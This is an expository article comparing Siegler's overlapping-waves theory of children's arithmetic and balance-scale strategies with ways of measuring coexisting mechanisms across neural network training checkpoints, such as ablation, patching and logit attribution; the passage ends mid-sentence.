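# Coexisting and competing mechanisms in neural network training, and whether they form overlapping waves

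## Stages and overlapping waves in children, and the terms needed for networks

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by repeatedly making small adjustments to a large set of numbers inside it. A trained network may hold several ways of solving the same task, and how much each contributes to its answers can shift during training. Researchers can follow these shifts by saving copies of the network at many points in training and examining them later. There are two competing descriptions of what they find. In the first, one way of solving the task governs the network's answers until another replaces it. In the second, several ways coexist for long periods, and their influence rises and falls gradually. The second description comes from the developmental psychologist Robert Siegler, who proposed it for children and called it overlapping waves. By then, psychologists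 had argued for decades over whether children's thinking changes in steps, and they had already met several of the difficulties that researchers now face when comparing saved copies of a network.

Suppose an experimenter asks a five-year-old to add 3 and 4. The child raises three fingers, then four more, counts them all and answers seven. A few minutes later the experimenter asks again, and the child immediately answers seven from memory. The child's understanding of addition can hardly have changed in that time. Under a theory that five-year-olds have only one way of adding, one of the two trials must be noise.

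Stage theories were long the norm. Siegler, in *Emerging Minds* (1996), compares them to a staircase, in which a child thinks in one way for an extended period, then shifts suddenly to a higher way of thinking and stays there for another extended period. He associates the image above all with the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose theory has children moving from sensorimotor activity to preoperational thinking at about 2, to concrete operations at 7 and to formal operations at 12. Robbie Case, a later stage theorist, placed the shifts at 18 months, 5 years and 11 years. Single skills were also described as a series of stages. On the usual account, kindergartners add by counting from one, first to third graders count up from the larger number, and older children remember the answer. Siegler remarks that his own children never seemed to develop in such neat steps.

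Siegler's alternative keeps the idea that children come to use better methods but drops the idea that they use only one at a time. A strategy here is a way of getting from question to answer. According to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model*, children of any one age use several strategies, rely increasingly on the more advanced ones as they gain experience, and develop both by changing how they use existing strategies and by discovering new ones. On a plot of how often a child uses each strategy at each age, each curve rises and falls like a wave, and the waves overlap at almost every age. Siegler also argues that having several strategies helps children only if they choose among them well rather than at random, using the fast one when speed matters and the accurate one when accuracy does.

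### How averaging misled researchers about addition

Siegler's best-known evidence concerns the theory that first and second graders add by the "min" strategy, which means starting from the larger number and counting up by the smaller one. For 3+6, the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". Psychologists had accepted this theory for some fifteen years. If children do add this way, their solution times should increase linearly with the smaller number, because it determines how many counts they make. Studies found this pattern in Europe and North America, in ordinary classrooms and special education, and for both groups and individual children.

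In a 1987 article, *The perils of averaging data over strategies*, Siegler repeated the timing measurements with kindergartners, first graders and second graders, and also asked the children how they solved the problems. Siegler (1988) summarizes the results in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*. When all trials were averaged, solution times again rose linearly with the smaller number, so the old analysis would have led to the old conclusion. But the children described five different approaches, most children used at least three of them, and the min strategy accounted for only 36% of trials.

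Young children might report their own thinking inaccurately, so Siegler checked the reports against solution times by sorting the trials by the strategy the child reported. On trials where children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the pooled data. On trials where they reported any other strategy, it never explained as much as 40%. If the reports had been unrelated to the strategies children used, the model should have fit both sets of trials about equally well.

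A line of algebra makes it clear how the average could look so clean. Let $m$ be the smaller number. Suppose that on a fraction $p$ of trials a child uses the min strategy and takes time $a + bm$, and that on the rest the child does something else, which takes time $c$ whatever $m$ is. The average time is then

$$pa + (1-p)c + pbm.$$

This is still a straight line in $m$, but its slope is $pb$ instead of the $b$ that pure use of the min strategy would give. The graph has the same form whether $p$ is 0.36 or 1, and an experimenter who does not know beforehand how long one count takes cannot tell whether a shallow slope comes from mixed strategies or fast counting. The formula leaves out that real children's choice of strategy depends on the problem and that counting from one takes longer on bigger sums. Even with these complications, a good fit on average does not show that children use a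 single strategy.

### How a child might choose between recall and counting

If children have several strategies, something must determine which one they use on a given trial. Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed an answer in 1984 with a computer simulation that had two strategies for addition, recall and finger-counting. *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025), which recasts that simulation as a neural network, describes its central idea as a "distribution of associations". In the child's memory, each problem is linked with varying strength to several answers, including wrong ones. A beginner may link 2+3 to 5 but also to 3, because 3 follows 2 in counting, and to 4, because 4 follows 3.

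In the version Siegler describes, the simulation retrieves an answer with a probability equal to the strength of that answer's link divided by the total strength of all the links for that problem. It states the answer only if the link is stronger than a threshold called the confidence criterion. Otherwise it tries retrieval again or uses a slower method such as counting. Siegler's example of a well-learned problem is 2+1, where the link to 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00. His example of a poorly learned problem is 3+5, where the strength is spread over many answers with no clear peak.

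If the threshold is set at 0.5 for illustration and the simulated child gets one attempt at recall, it will answer 2+1 from memory on about four trials in five and count on the rest, even though its knowledge is the same each time. On 3+5 no link clears the threshold, so the child always counts. This is enough to explain the five-year-old who counts out 3+4 and remembers it a few minutes later, because that problem is partway between the other two and the result of the draw can change from one attempt to the next.

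The learning rule is that each answer a child states strengthens the link between that answer and the problem. Counting usually gives the right answer, so it strengthens the right link until the child can recall the answer instead. Children who count more accurately therefore switch to recall sooner. Siegler reports that children who use back-up strategies such as counting more accurately also recall correctly more often, in addition, subtraction and word identification. Errors from the older strategy can also carry over to recall. Children who multiply by repeated addition sometimes add 4 one time too many or too few when working out 8×4, and get 36 or 28. Such errors are also among the most common when children answer from memory, and adults make them under time pressure.

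By 1988 Siegler had generalized the simulation. Each strategy now had a strength based on its past speed and accuracy, both on the current problem and across all problems, and the chance of choosing a strategy was proportional to its strength. This version reproduces a pattern seen in children. Kindergartners and first graders use the min strategy much more on 9+1 than on 5+5, although it saves work on both. Counting from one takes ten counts on either problem, while the min strategy takes one count on 9+1 and five on 5+5. Young children find each count slower and more error-prone when they start from a number other than one, so for a while counting from one still works better for them on 5+5. A child's mix of strategies therefore depends on the problems as well as on the child. A textbook figure based on Siegler's data, Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b)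 subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, is consistent with this. It shows that the more errors a problem provokes, the more often children use a visible strategy like finger-counting on it.

The simulations did not explain how a new strategy arises. To study that, Siegler and his student Eric Jenkins found 4- and 5-year-olds who gave no sign of knowing the min strategy and gave them seven addition problems a day for about thirty sessions. They filmed the children and asked after every problem how they had solved it. This dense observation during a change is called the microgenetic method, and it let them identify the trial on which a child first used the strategy. Seven of the nine children discovered it, some within the first five sessions and others only after the twenty-fifth. Some knew that they had found something new, but others insisted that they had counted from one when they had audibly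 started from the larger number. A child's report is therefore evidence of the strategy used, but not proof.

Children who discovered the min strategy did not immediately abandon their older ones. When the researchers introduced sums like 24+3, which are tedious to count from one but easy with the min strategy, its use rose within two sessions from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted at all, and it stayed high after ordinary problems returned. The sample was only nine children, but the result suggests that a strategy's use can rise quickly when conditions favor it, so "gradual" should not be read into every part of Siegler's theory. This still fits the overlapping-waves account as long as children keep using the older strategy as well.

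### The balance scale and the case for steps

The best evidence on the other side comes from the balance scale task, which Siegler himself put into its modern form. Children see a scale held level by a pin, with weights on pegs on either side, and predict what will happen when the pin is removed. In 1976 and 1981, Siegler proposed that children follow one of four rules, which *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes. Under Rule I, a child compares only the number of weights. Under Rule II, the child also compares their distances from the center, but only when the numbers are equal. Under Rule III, the child always considers both and guesses when they conflict. Under Rule IV, the child uses the correct method, multiplying weight by distance. On a well-chosen set of problems, each rule predicts a different pattern of right and wrong answers.

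Siegler had assigned children to rules using a cut-off that Jansen and van der Maas criticized as arbitrary in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997). They instead used latent class analysis, a statistical method that treats each child as a member of one of a few unobserved groups, gives each group its own probability of answering each problem correctly, and tests how many groups are needed to fit the data. The groups they found largely matched Siegler's rules. *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002), their study of 905 participants aged 5 to 19, again found distinct rules at different ages, along with some inconsistent use. In the earlier *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (2001), they tested directly whether children change from Rule I to Rule II suddenly. They gave 314 children a series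 of problems with equal weights in which one pile moved outward peg by peg and then back. A child who is only more sensitive to large distances should start and stop answering correctly at the same distance, whereas one who has switched rules should keep using the new rule for a while as the pile moves back, a lag known as hysteresis. Some children showed the lag, others jumped to correct answers and stayed there, and scores on the wider test fell into two clusters with few children in between. These results provided four of the five signs of a discontinuous change that the researchers had decided in advance to look for.

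Few children showed the two most telling signs. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), count 7 children out of 314 with the lag and 26 with a lasting jump, against 11 who switched back and forth at the same distance. Nine children also jumped in a control series where only the shade of the weights changed. Most of the rest held to one rule throughout, so they provide little evidence about what a transition looks like. Schapiro and McClelland also object that latent class analysis assumes discrete groups, and that its results can depend on constraints the analyst has to choose. Their main argument is that a small neural network whose knowledge changes only in tiny increments produced the same four signs when they added some random variation and let it keep learning from its own answers during the test. A few children changed more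 sharply than the network ever did.

Jansen and van der Maas's 2002 article presents its model as a restricted form of overlapping waves that allows both sudden and gradual transitions. Children seemed to alternate between Rule II and Rule III, which suggests a gradual transition there. A later experiment by Jansen and colleagues, with 420 children, fits this account. A series of problems that made distance increasingly conspicuous led an estimated 46% of Rule I children to switch to Rule II, while children already using Rule II kept using it. The same task can therefore contain one transition that looks sudden and another that looks gradual. Because a continuously changing network can produce step-like answers, answers alone may not show which kind of change occurred. Researchers can examine a network's internals to find out, which psychologists could not do with children.

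### Weights, loss and checkpoints

Schapiro and McClelland describe the knowledge in such a network as the weights, which are numbers, of the connections between simple, neuron-like units. Each unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to get its own activity. This description also fits a large language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, but such a model has billions of weights.

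A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "3+4=", it computes a score for every token that could come next. That score is the token's logit. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities: if token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "7" exceeds that of "8" by 2, the model gives "7" about 7.4 times the probability of "8", since $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Researchers often report logit differences rather than accuracy because a difference can grow steadily for a long time before the top-ranked answer changes.

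The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For one token the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.3. In one training step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. For a weight $w$, with step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the basic form of the update is

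$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - \eta\lambda w,$$

where the middle term follows the loss $L$ downhill and the last one is the decay. A group of weights that does little to reduce the loss will fade under this rule, since nothing offsets the shrinkage. Weight decay plays a large part in many accounts of grokking, where a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training examples.

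A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Studying a series of checkpoints is like visiting the same child repeatedly, except that a researcher can test a checkpoint on a million questions without changing it, whereas the children in the balance-scale studies learned from being tested. But researchers will miss any strategy that appears and disappears between two checkpoints.

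### Parts of a network, and how to find out what they do

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which add to the values in them. The adding is done by attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. An attention head moves information between positions. It scores each earlier token's relevance to the current one and brings over information from the tokens that score highest. An MLP neuron works within a single position. It becomes active when the list there has a certain pattern, then adds a fixed set of numbers scaled by its activity. On "3+4=", attention heads might carry the 3 and the 4 to the last position, where neurons might respond to the pair and raise the logit of "7".

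The heads and neurons that together carry out a strategy form a circuit, or mechanism. A strategy is defined by the answers it predicts, and one can study it by observing behavior, as Siegler did with solution times. Two quite different mechanisms could in principle carry out the same strategy, so it helps to distinguish the two terms.

Coexistence can mean something different in networks than in children. The child who counts on fingers in one trial recalls the answer in another, so researchers can measure each strategy's share by counting trials. A checkpoint computes the same logits every time it receives the same text, and because its parts add their outputs together, two mechanisms may both contribute to a single answer. A strategy's share of a network's behavior is therefore sometimes a fraction of questions and sometimes a fraction of the contributions to each answer, and a reported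 share means little unless the measure is stated.

Ablation is the simplest way to find out what part of a network contributes to its abilities. The researcher sets the part's activity to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and records what the network can no longer do. If accuracy on addition drops sharply while other abilities remain, the part matters for addition. If nothing changes, the part may be irrelevant, or another part may have compensated for its loss. Ablation can therefore understate the role of a mechanism that has a working substitute, and we should expect substitutes where several strategies coexist.

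Activation patching is a narrower test, of whether a part carries particular information that the network uses. The researcher runs the network on "3+4=" and records the part's activity, then runs it on "3+5=" and, partway through, replaces the part's activity with the recorded one. If the answer moves from 8 toward 7, the part carries information about the second number that the network uses. If the answer stays at 8, either the part does not carry that information or the rest of the network gets it by another route. Because the patched activity comes from a real input, patching usually disturbs the network less than switching a part off.

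The last few terms describe two ways a language model can produce an answer. In in-context learning (ICL), the model uses examples in its prompt, the text it is given, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt pairs the made-up word "dax" with "red" and "wug" with "blue", then repeats "dax", the model can continue with "red" even though neither made-up word appeared in training. In in-weights learning (IWL), the model uses associations stored in its weights during training, as when it completes "The capital of France is". The two can conflict. If "dax" was always paired with "green" in training but is paired with "red" in the prompt, ICL predicts "red" and IWL predicts "green", so the model's answer indicates which had more influence.

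One mechanism for ICL is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. In the sequence "dax red wug blue dax", it finds the first "dax" and raises the logit of "red". It normally depends on a second head in an earlier layer, and neither head is much use for this purpose without the other. The earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "red" carries the label "preceded by dax". At the final "dax", the induction head attends to the token with that label and copies "red".

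## Stating what each picture predicts for a series of checkpoints

Discrete replacement and overlapping waves are both claims about how much each strategy contributes to a network's answers as training goes on. To test them, a researcher must first choose how to measure that contribution. A strategy's share at a checkpoint is the part of the network's behavior due to that strategy, on a stated measure and set of questions. The share can change with the questions, just as children use the min strategy more on 9+1 than on 5+5.

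Psychologists studying children sort trials by strategy and count them. In *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model*, De Bordes, Boom and colleagues (2019) asked 66 children of about 11 which way the last gear in a chain would turn, and had them explain their method at ten points. The researchers gave each explanation one of five mutually exclusive codes and set aside the 5% that fitted none. Shares measured this way add up to 100% by construction. Someone sorting a network's answers should also report those that no listed strategy explains, or the list will look more complete than it is.

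Consider a hypothetical network that is learning two-digit addition and has three strategies. Recall produces a stored answer, which is right for the 20% of test questions that also appeared in training and wrong for the rest. The shortcut adds tens and units separately and ignores the carry, so it gives 52 for 34+28. It is right on the 60% of test questions that need no carry. The full method carries properly and is always right. Assume for now that each answer comes from one strategy, chosen independently of the question. If $r$, $s$ and $f$ are the shares of answers produced by recall, the shortcut and the full method, accuracy is $0.2r + 0.6s + f$.

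| Checkpoint | Recall | Shortcut | Full method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 24% |
| 2 | 55% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% | 85% | 92% |

The shortcut rises from 10% to 50% and falls back to 10%, which is a clear wave. A second network that never uses the shortcut can have exactly the same accuracy as the first at all five checkpoints (24%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 92%) if its full method has shares of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% and recall has the rest. An accuracy curve therefore cannot show whether there was a wave, but the kinds of mistakes each network makes can. At checkpoint 3, the first network leaves out the carry on half of the questions that need one, while the second has no mechanism for making that mistake.

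The same shares can also give different accuracies if mechanisms don't operate on questions at random. If recall has a share of 20% and the network has stored answers to 20% of the questions, recall contributes 4 points of accuracy when it operates on questions at random, and 20 points when it operates only on those with stored answers. Siegler made the same point about children, who benefit from having several strategies only if they choose well among them.

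Labeling each checkpoint by its largest share discards even more information. The table would then read recall, recall, shortcut, full method, full method, which looks like three stages. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use such a label, the "dominant phase", in a study of questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They also found that the earliest strategy, picking the country mentioned more often in the training text, still affected answers late in training, long after it stopped being dominant.

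### Four patterns in the shares

Discrete replacement predicts that one strategy has nearly the whole share at almost every checkpoint, and that any mixture occurs only during a brief changeover. The researcher should set numbers for "nearly" and "brief" before looking at the curves. One possible rule allows two strategies to both exceed 10% for at most a twentieth of the training run. The first network in the example would far exceed that limit, since at least two of its strategies exceed 10% at three of the five checkpoints.

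Psychologists have tried to set such rules in advance. Van Der Maas and Molenaar's *Stagewise cognitive development* took them from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics about systems in which gradual changes in conditions can produce a sudden jump in the outcome. *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* uses five signs from the same theory: scores in two clusters, a range between them that almost nobody occupies, a sudden jump, hysteresis, and divergence. The children showed all but divergence. The first two signs are easy to adapt to networks. A researcher can train the same network many times from different random starting weights and compare the copies at a single training step. If the copies switch abruptly at different steps, measurements of the new strategy's share should form two clusters with little in between. If they all change slowly, most copies in mid-transition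 should have intermediate values.

Whether a network passes such a test depends partly on how the researcher runs the test. In *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996) applied criteria from catastrophe theory to a small network that learned the balance scale. They found no stage transitions and concluded that networks of this type could not reproduce the results from children. Schapiro and McClelland later found most of the signs in a similar network under different conditions, so the negative result evidently did not rule out step-like behavior in all networks of this type.

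Under gradual reweighting, all the mechanisms are present at the start of the period in question and only their shares change. A mechanism that dominates later should therefore be detectable in earlier checkpoints, for instance by patching, while its share is still small. If a careful search doesn't find it, that counts against reweighting. Measuring the shares alone is not enough, because a share of zero fits both a mechanism that does not exist and one that exists but is always outweighed. Reweighting can also be fast, as the children's rapid shift to the min strategy on sums like 24+3 showed.

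A third possibility is that a mechanism forms abruptly but is reweighted slowly. It is missing at one checkpoint and works a few checkpoints later, but its share then grows slowly, and the older strategies fade just as slowly. Evidence about the network's parts should show a sharp change, and the shares should show a long slope starting at about that point. The children's discovery of the min strategy is close to this pattern, since it began on an identifiable trial but did not end their use of older strategies. The sudden formation of a circuit is therefore not an argument against overlapping waves. If the share jumps as fast as the mechanism forms and the old strategy disappears at the same time, the data fit replacement better.

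The final pattern is lasting coexistence, in which the shares level off and no strategy takes over. It predicts that further training will leave the smaller shares roughly where they are, and that ablating a minor mechanism at the final checkpoint will still change some answers. A share that keeps shrinking with further training would count against it. Lasting coexistence contradicts discrete replacement but does not by itself establish waves, because a network whose three strategies stayed at 40%, 35% and 25% throughout training would have overlap without waves.

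### Choosing one strategy or adding several together

Several mechanisms may contribute to one answer within a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to logits), although the example so far has credited each answer to a single strategy. For 34+28, the full method might raise the logit of 62 by 3 relative to 52, while the shortcut raises the logit of 52 by 2 relative to 62. The logit of 62 would then be higher by 1, so the network would give 62 about 2.7 times the probability of 52. Without the shortcut, the ratio would be about 20.

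If shares are fractions of questions, the full method gets all of this one, because 62 came out on top. Both mechanisms get a share if we instead divide up each answer's logit. Dividing each contribution by the net lead of 1 would give shares of 300% and −200%, so it makes more sense to divide the absolute size of each by the sum of the two sizes, which gives 60% for the full method and 40% for the shortcut. On 31+24, which has no carry, both mechanisms favor 55, so their contributions add together.

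The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same checkpoints. Suppose the shortcut's contribution on 34+28 stays at 2 over five checkpoints while the full method's grows from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The shortcut determines the top answer at the first two checkpoints, the two methods tie at the third, and the full method determines it at the last two, which looks like replacement. Measured by the sizes of the contributions, the full method's share rises from 0% to 33%, 50%, 60% and 67%. When two papers disagree about whether a change was sudden, the first thing to check is whether they used the same measure.

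Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied addition of this kind in Pythia-2.8b, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and used direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each part of the network directly adds to the logit of each possible next word. The method works because the step from the parts' summed outputs to the logits is close to linear. Some attention heads attended to "Colosseum" and raised the logits of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attended to "country of" and raised many countries, whatever the subject. A third group did both, and MLPs also raised many countries. All of these sources raised "Italy". Most of the mechanisms could not do the task alone, and some operated even when they did not help. For example, one head raised "basketball"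 on a prompt asking for Michael Jordan's country.

This is good evidence that networks combine several mechanisms in one answer, but weaker evidence of competing strategies. A head that raises the logits of all countries supplies only part of the answer to where the Colosseum is, and the heads that read the subject supply another part. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) tests a more direct competition, between a capital city the model has memorized and a different one given in the prompt. It measures how much more each attention head adds to one city's logit than to the other's. The sign of this difference shows which source the head favors, and a logit-based share needs this sort of measurement. Direct attribution still misses any effect that a part has by changing what later parts do, so one should compare it with the results of ablation or patching.

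If a strategy's share is the fraction of questions it answers, most comparisons with Siegler's children still apply. A researcher can plot how often each strategy produces the answer, see whether old strategies persist after better ones appear, and test whether each strategy operates mainly where it works well. The exception is that a checkpoint cannot show how a child's strategy varies when the same problem is repeated, so researchers have to use variation across questions instead. If a share is the fraction of the logit that a strategy contributes, researchers can still ask whether strategies coexist and whether their influence rises and falls. Asking how the network chooses between them makes less sense, since they may all be operating. Siegler's explanations based on speed also no longer apply, because every forward pass goes through the same layers and no strategy takes longer than another.

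The contrast with children is also imperfect. Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church (1993), in *Transitions in Concept Acquisition*, describe children who express one belief about a problem in speech and, at the same time, a different one in gesture. They argue that having both beliefs active defines a child in transition, and that such children are especially ready to learn. Ardiale and Lemaire (2013), in *Within-item strategy switching in arithmetic*, told third, fifth and seventh graders how to round the numbers in a sum like 32+54, then let them change method after one second. Children switched partway through some problems, more often when they had first been told to use the worse method. Recording one strategy per trial is therefore an approximation, though it seems to have been a good one for counting and recall.

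Psychologists have also debated whether children on the balance scale follow a rule or add up cues. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, turned the second idea into a formula. Let $\Delta w$ be how many more weights there are on the right than on the left, and $\Delta d$ how much farther from the center they are. The child computes

$$\theta = \alpha\,\Delta w + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta d,$$

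answers "right" if $\theta$ is above a personal threshold $C$, "left" if it is below $-C$, and "balance" otherwise. Take a child with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $C = 0.5$, and a scale with one extra weight on the left. If the weights on the right are one peg farther out, $\theta$ is −0.2 and the child answers "balance". If they are four pegs farther out, $\theta$ is 1.0 and the child answers "right". A child who follows Rule I, and looks only at the number of weights, answers "left" both times.

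A rule predicts the same response to all problems of one type, whereas adding the cues predicts a response that depends on the size of each cue. On a paper-and-pencil test with 779 children, a model with distinct rules fitted best. In an online game with 808 children, which had time pressure and immediate feedback, the best model combined distinct groups with an effect of cue size. The same test can be run on a checkpoint using only its outputs. If one strategy takes over on each question, slightly strengthening the evidence for the other should usually change nothing. If the network adds contributions from both, the difference between the logits should shift a little each time.

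### A wave from a choice that the designers built in

Rahman and Shrager's Small Math Model is a neural network that chooses between strategies because its designers gave it two and a rule for choosing. It learns to add numbers from 1 to 5 and to count. For a sum, it can either recall an answer or count on simulated fingers, using the counting skill it has learned so far. It estimates its confidence from the entropy of its possible answers, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. Entropy is high when the probability is spread out. Five equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.61, while a 90% to 10% split between two answers has an entropy of 0.33. If the model counted whenever entropy exceeded 1, it would count in the first case and recall in the second. As in the 1984 simulation, the answers it gets by counting gradually train recall.

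In the simulations, finger-counting rose to a peak while accuracy on addition climbed rapidly. Finger-counting then went through several smaller peaks and declined to zero. For 3+4, the model at first spread its probability over wrong answers such as 3, 4 and 5, but by the end it assigned nearly all the probability to 7. When addition was introduced before the model had practiced counting, the two interfered with each other early on, but further training soon overcame this.

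The simulation shows that choosing by confidence and learning from the back-up strategy are together enough to produce a wave. It cannot show that a network trained only to give right answers would develop two strategies or a way of choosing between them, because Rahman and Shrager supplied both. The final decline of counting also follows almost directly from the design, since the rule no longer selects counting once recall is confident on every sum. The timing and shape of the wave, and the dependence on when addition began, were less predetermined, so these are the results that count as findings about learning.

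*Two Plus Three Is Five* (Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland, 2014) describes a model with less built in. The model first attempts to recall the answer. If that fails, it picks one small action after another, such as raising a finger while saying the next number, or counting all the raised fingers, and no strategy exists in it as a unit. The researchers started it off with the actions for counting out both numbers and a slight tendency to keep counting, and afterward labeled each solution from its sequence of actions. Newer methods, including the min strategy, still gradually became more common relative to the old one. A wave therefore does not require a choice between whole strategies, at least in a model with these starting tendencies.

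Their labels also show how much a strategy's share depends on which strategies are listed. On 13% of trials, the model recalled the larger number but then continued as if counting out both. Psychologists had not reported this method in children, and Hansen and colleagues grouped it with the older strategy for comparison with the children's data. Children's finger-counting has similar subdivisions. Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 children for three years from the age of four and a half. The typical child first represented both numbers separately on the fingers, then counted through both in one continuous sequence, and later kept one number in mind and used fingers only for the other. A single curve for finger-counting, like the one from the Small Math Model, would hide this progression. The middle method was also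 associated with poor performance on addition, although it was a step toward a better method, so a strategy's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate its place in the order.

### Overlap among skills is a different question

Some studies of checkpoints report that a network learns many things at once, which can be mistaken for evidence of overlapping waves. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, made an early comparison of this kind between language models and children. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, from different random starts. Every 100 steps, they ran 96 tests, mostly of grammar, in which the model should give a correct sentence a higher probability than a matched incorrect one. They asked whether learning was sequential, with harder skills starting to improve only after the model had mastered easier ones, or parallel, with all skills improving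 from the start at different speeds.

Learning looked parallel, with 95% of the 64 tests on which every copy ended above chance showing improvement within the first 300 steps. The copies also approached their final scores on the tests in a fairly consistent order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between copies. On the three grammatical skills that the researchers could compare with data from 54 children, 46 of the 48 copies followed the children's order. *Logic Before Language* (2026) describes such orders as broadly consistent across random starts, families of models and mixtures of training data. A consistent order does not favor either picture, though, because the staircase picture also predicts a fixed order.

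The overlap here is between different skills, which need not compete. A model can get better at questions and relative clauses together until it is perfect at both. Strategies for one task do compete when they predict different answers to the same input, because the network can rank only one answer first. Skills can therefore be learned in parallel even if, within each skill, one strategy replaces another in a discrete step. A network could change abruptly from one rule to another for questions, and do the same for relative clauses, while its average scores on both rose from the first steps.

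In Evanson and colleagues' own results, the overall score on one skill does not show which strategy the models used. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can get the verb right by matching it to "cat", which is the grammatical rule, or to "lady", the nearest noun. The two strategies give different verbs when one noun is singular and the other plural. On the hardest type of sentence, the small models scored above chance overall, but never on the cases where the nouns differed in number. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text got over 75% of those cases right. Matching the nearest noun could account for the small models' whole improvement, which became clear only when the researchers scored the sentences with matching and differing nouns separately.

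## Choosing test questions that separate the strategies: comparing entities during pretraining

Sentences with one singular and one plural noun revealed how the models chose their verbs, because the two strategies give different answers on them. With any series of checkpoints, the first step is likewise to list the strategies the network might be using for the task and find questions on which their answers differ. If every listed strategy gives the same answer to a question, the network's answer cannot show which one it used.

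Siegler designed his balance-scale problems this way. Hofman and colleagues tabulate the percentage of correct answers expected from each rule on each type of problem. When the two sides have equal numbers of weights at different distances, a child following Rule I should always be wrong and a child following any later rule should always be right. Other problems put more weights on one side but place the weights on the other side farther out. If the side with more weights goes down, a child following Rule I or II should always be right, while a child following Rule III guesses and should be right a third of the time. A child who advances to Rule III will therefore do worse on these problems, so falling accuracy can mean that the learner has changed strategy rather than forgotten something.

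Chan and colleagues took this step with language models, asking them to compare countries, U.S. states, universities, films and people. They settled on three candidate strategies. A network using the frequency strategy picks the name that has appeared more often in its training text so far. With the position strategy it picks whichever name comes first in the question, or whichever comes last. With the value strategy it picks the correct answer by comparing the true quantities, such as areas. France appears about 212 million times in the training text of OLMo-2, a family of openly released language models, and Brazil only 67 million times, although Brazil is about fifteen times larger. When the question is which country is larger, the strategies predict these answers:

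| Strategy | "France and Brazil" | "Brazil and France" |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent name | France | France |
| First name | France | Brazil |
| Last name | Brazil | France |
| Larger area | Brazil | Brazil |

Both columns are needed. With France first, the frequency strategy and a preference for the first name give the same answer, and with Brazil first, that preference gives the correct answer. Asking in both orders gives each strategy a distinct pattern of answers. Some pairs also need a different question. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million, so frequency and area both point to China in either order. Asking which country is *smaller* separates them, because a network that picks the more familiar name will still choose China. Tests of in-context learning apply the same principle by using prompts that contradict what the model learned in training.

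### Predicting the network's choices from three cues

A real checkpoint seldom follows one pattern on every pair. To measure how much each strategy mattered, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several quantities. The outcome here is the network's choice, whether or not it is correct. If a question names $A$ first and $B$ second, the regression estimates the probability that the network picks $A$ as

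$$P(A) = \sigma\!\left(b + w_F \log\frac{c_A}{c_B} + w_V \log\frac{v_A}{v_B}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $c$ is the number of times a name has appeared in training up to that checkpoint and $v$ is the true value, such as area. The constant $b$ captures position, because a positive $b$ favors the first name whatever the names are. The researchers fitted the regression separately at each checkpoint and tested it on questions left out of the fitting.

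Suppose a network has $b = 0.5$, $w_F = 2$ and $w_V = 1$, with logarithms to base 10. For "France and Brazil", the sum in the brackets is about 0.3, so the network picks France 58% of the time. For "Brazil and France", the sum is about 0.7, so it picks Brazil 67% of the time. Frequency and area each have a larger effect than position on this pair, but they nearly cancel out, so someone who looked only at the network's most likely answers would conclude that it goes by position.

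*Drop-one accuracy* measures how much a cue influences the network's choices. It is the drop in the regression's accuracy at predicting those choices when the regression is refitted without that cue. If the regression predicts 85% of choices with all three cues and 75% without frequency, the drop-one accuracy of frequency is 10 percentage points.

This is not a share of answers, and it can be far smaller than one. Take a network that always picks the first name. Without $b$, the regression has to predict the same country in both orders, so it is right half the time, and position gets a drop-one accuracy of 50. Now take a network that always picks the more frequent name. Without frequency, the regression can fall back on area, because the two are correlated: across countries, the correlation between the logarithms of mentions and area is 0.62. If those logarithms follow a joint normal distribution,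 the more frequent of two countries is also the larger one in a proportion

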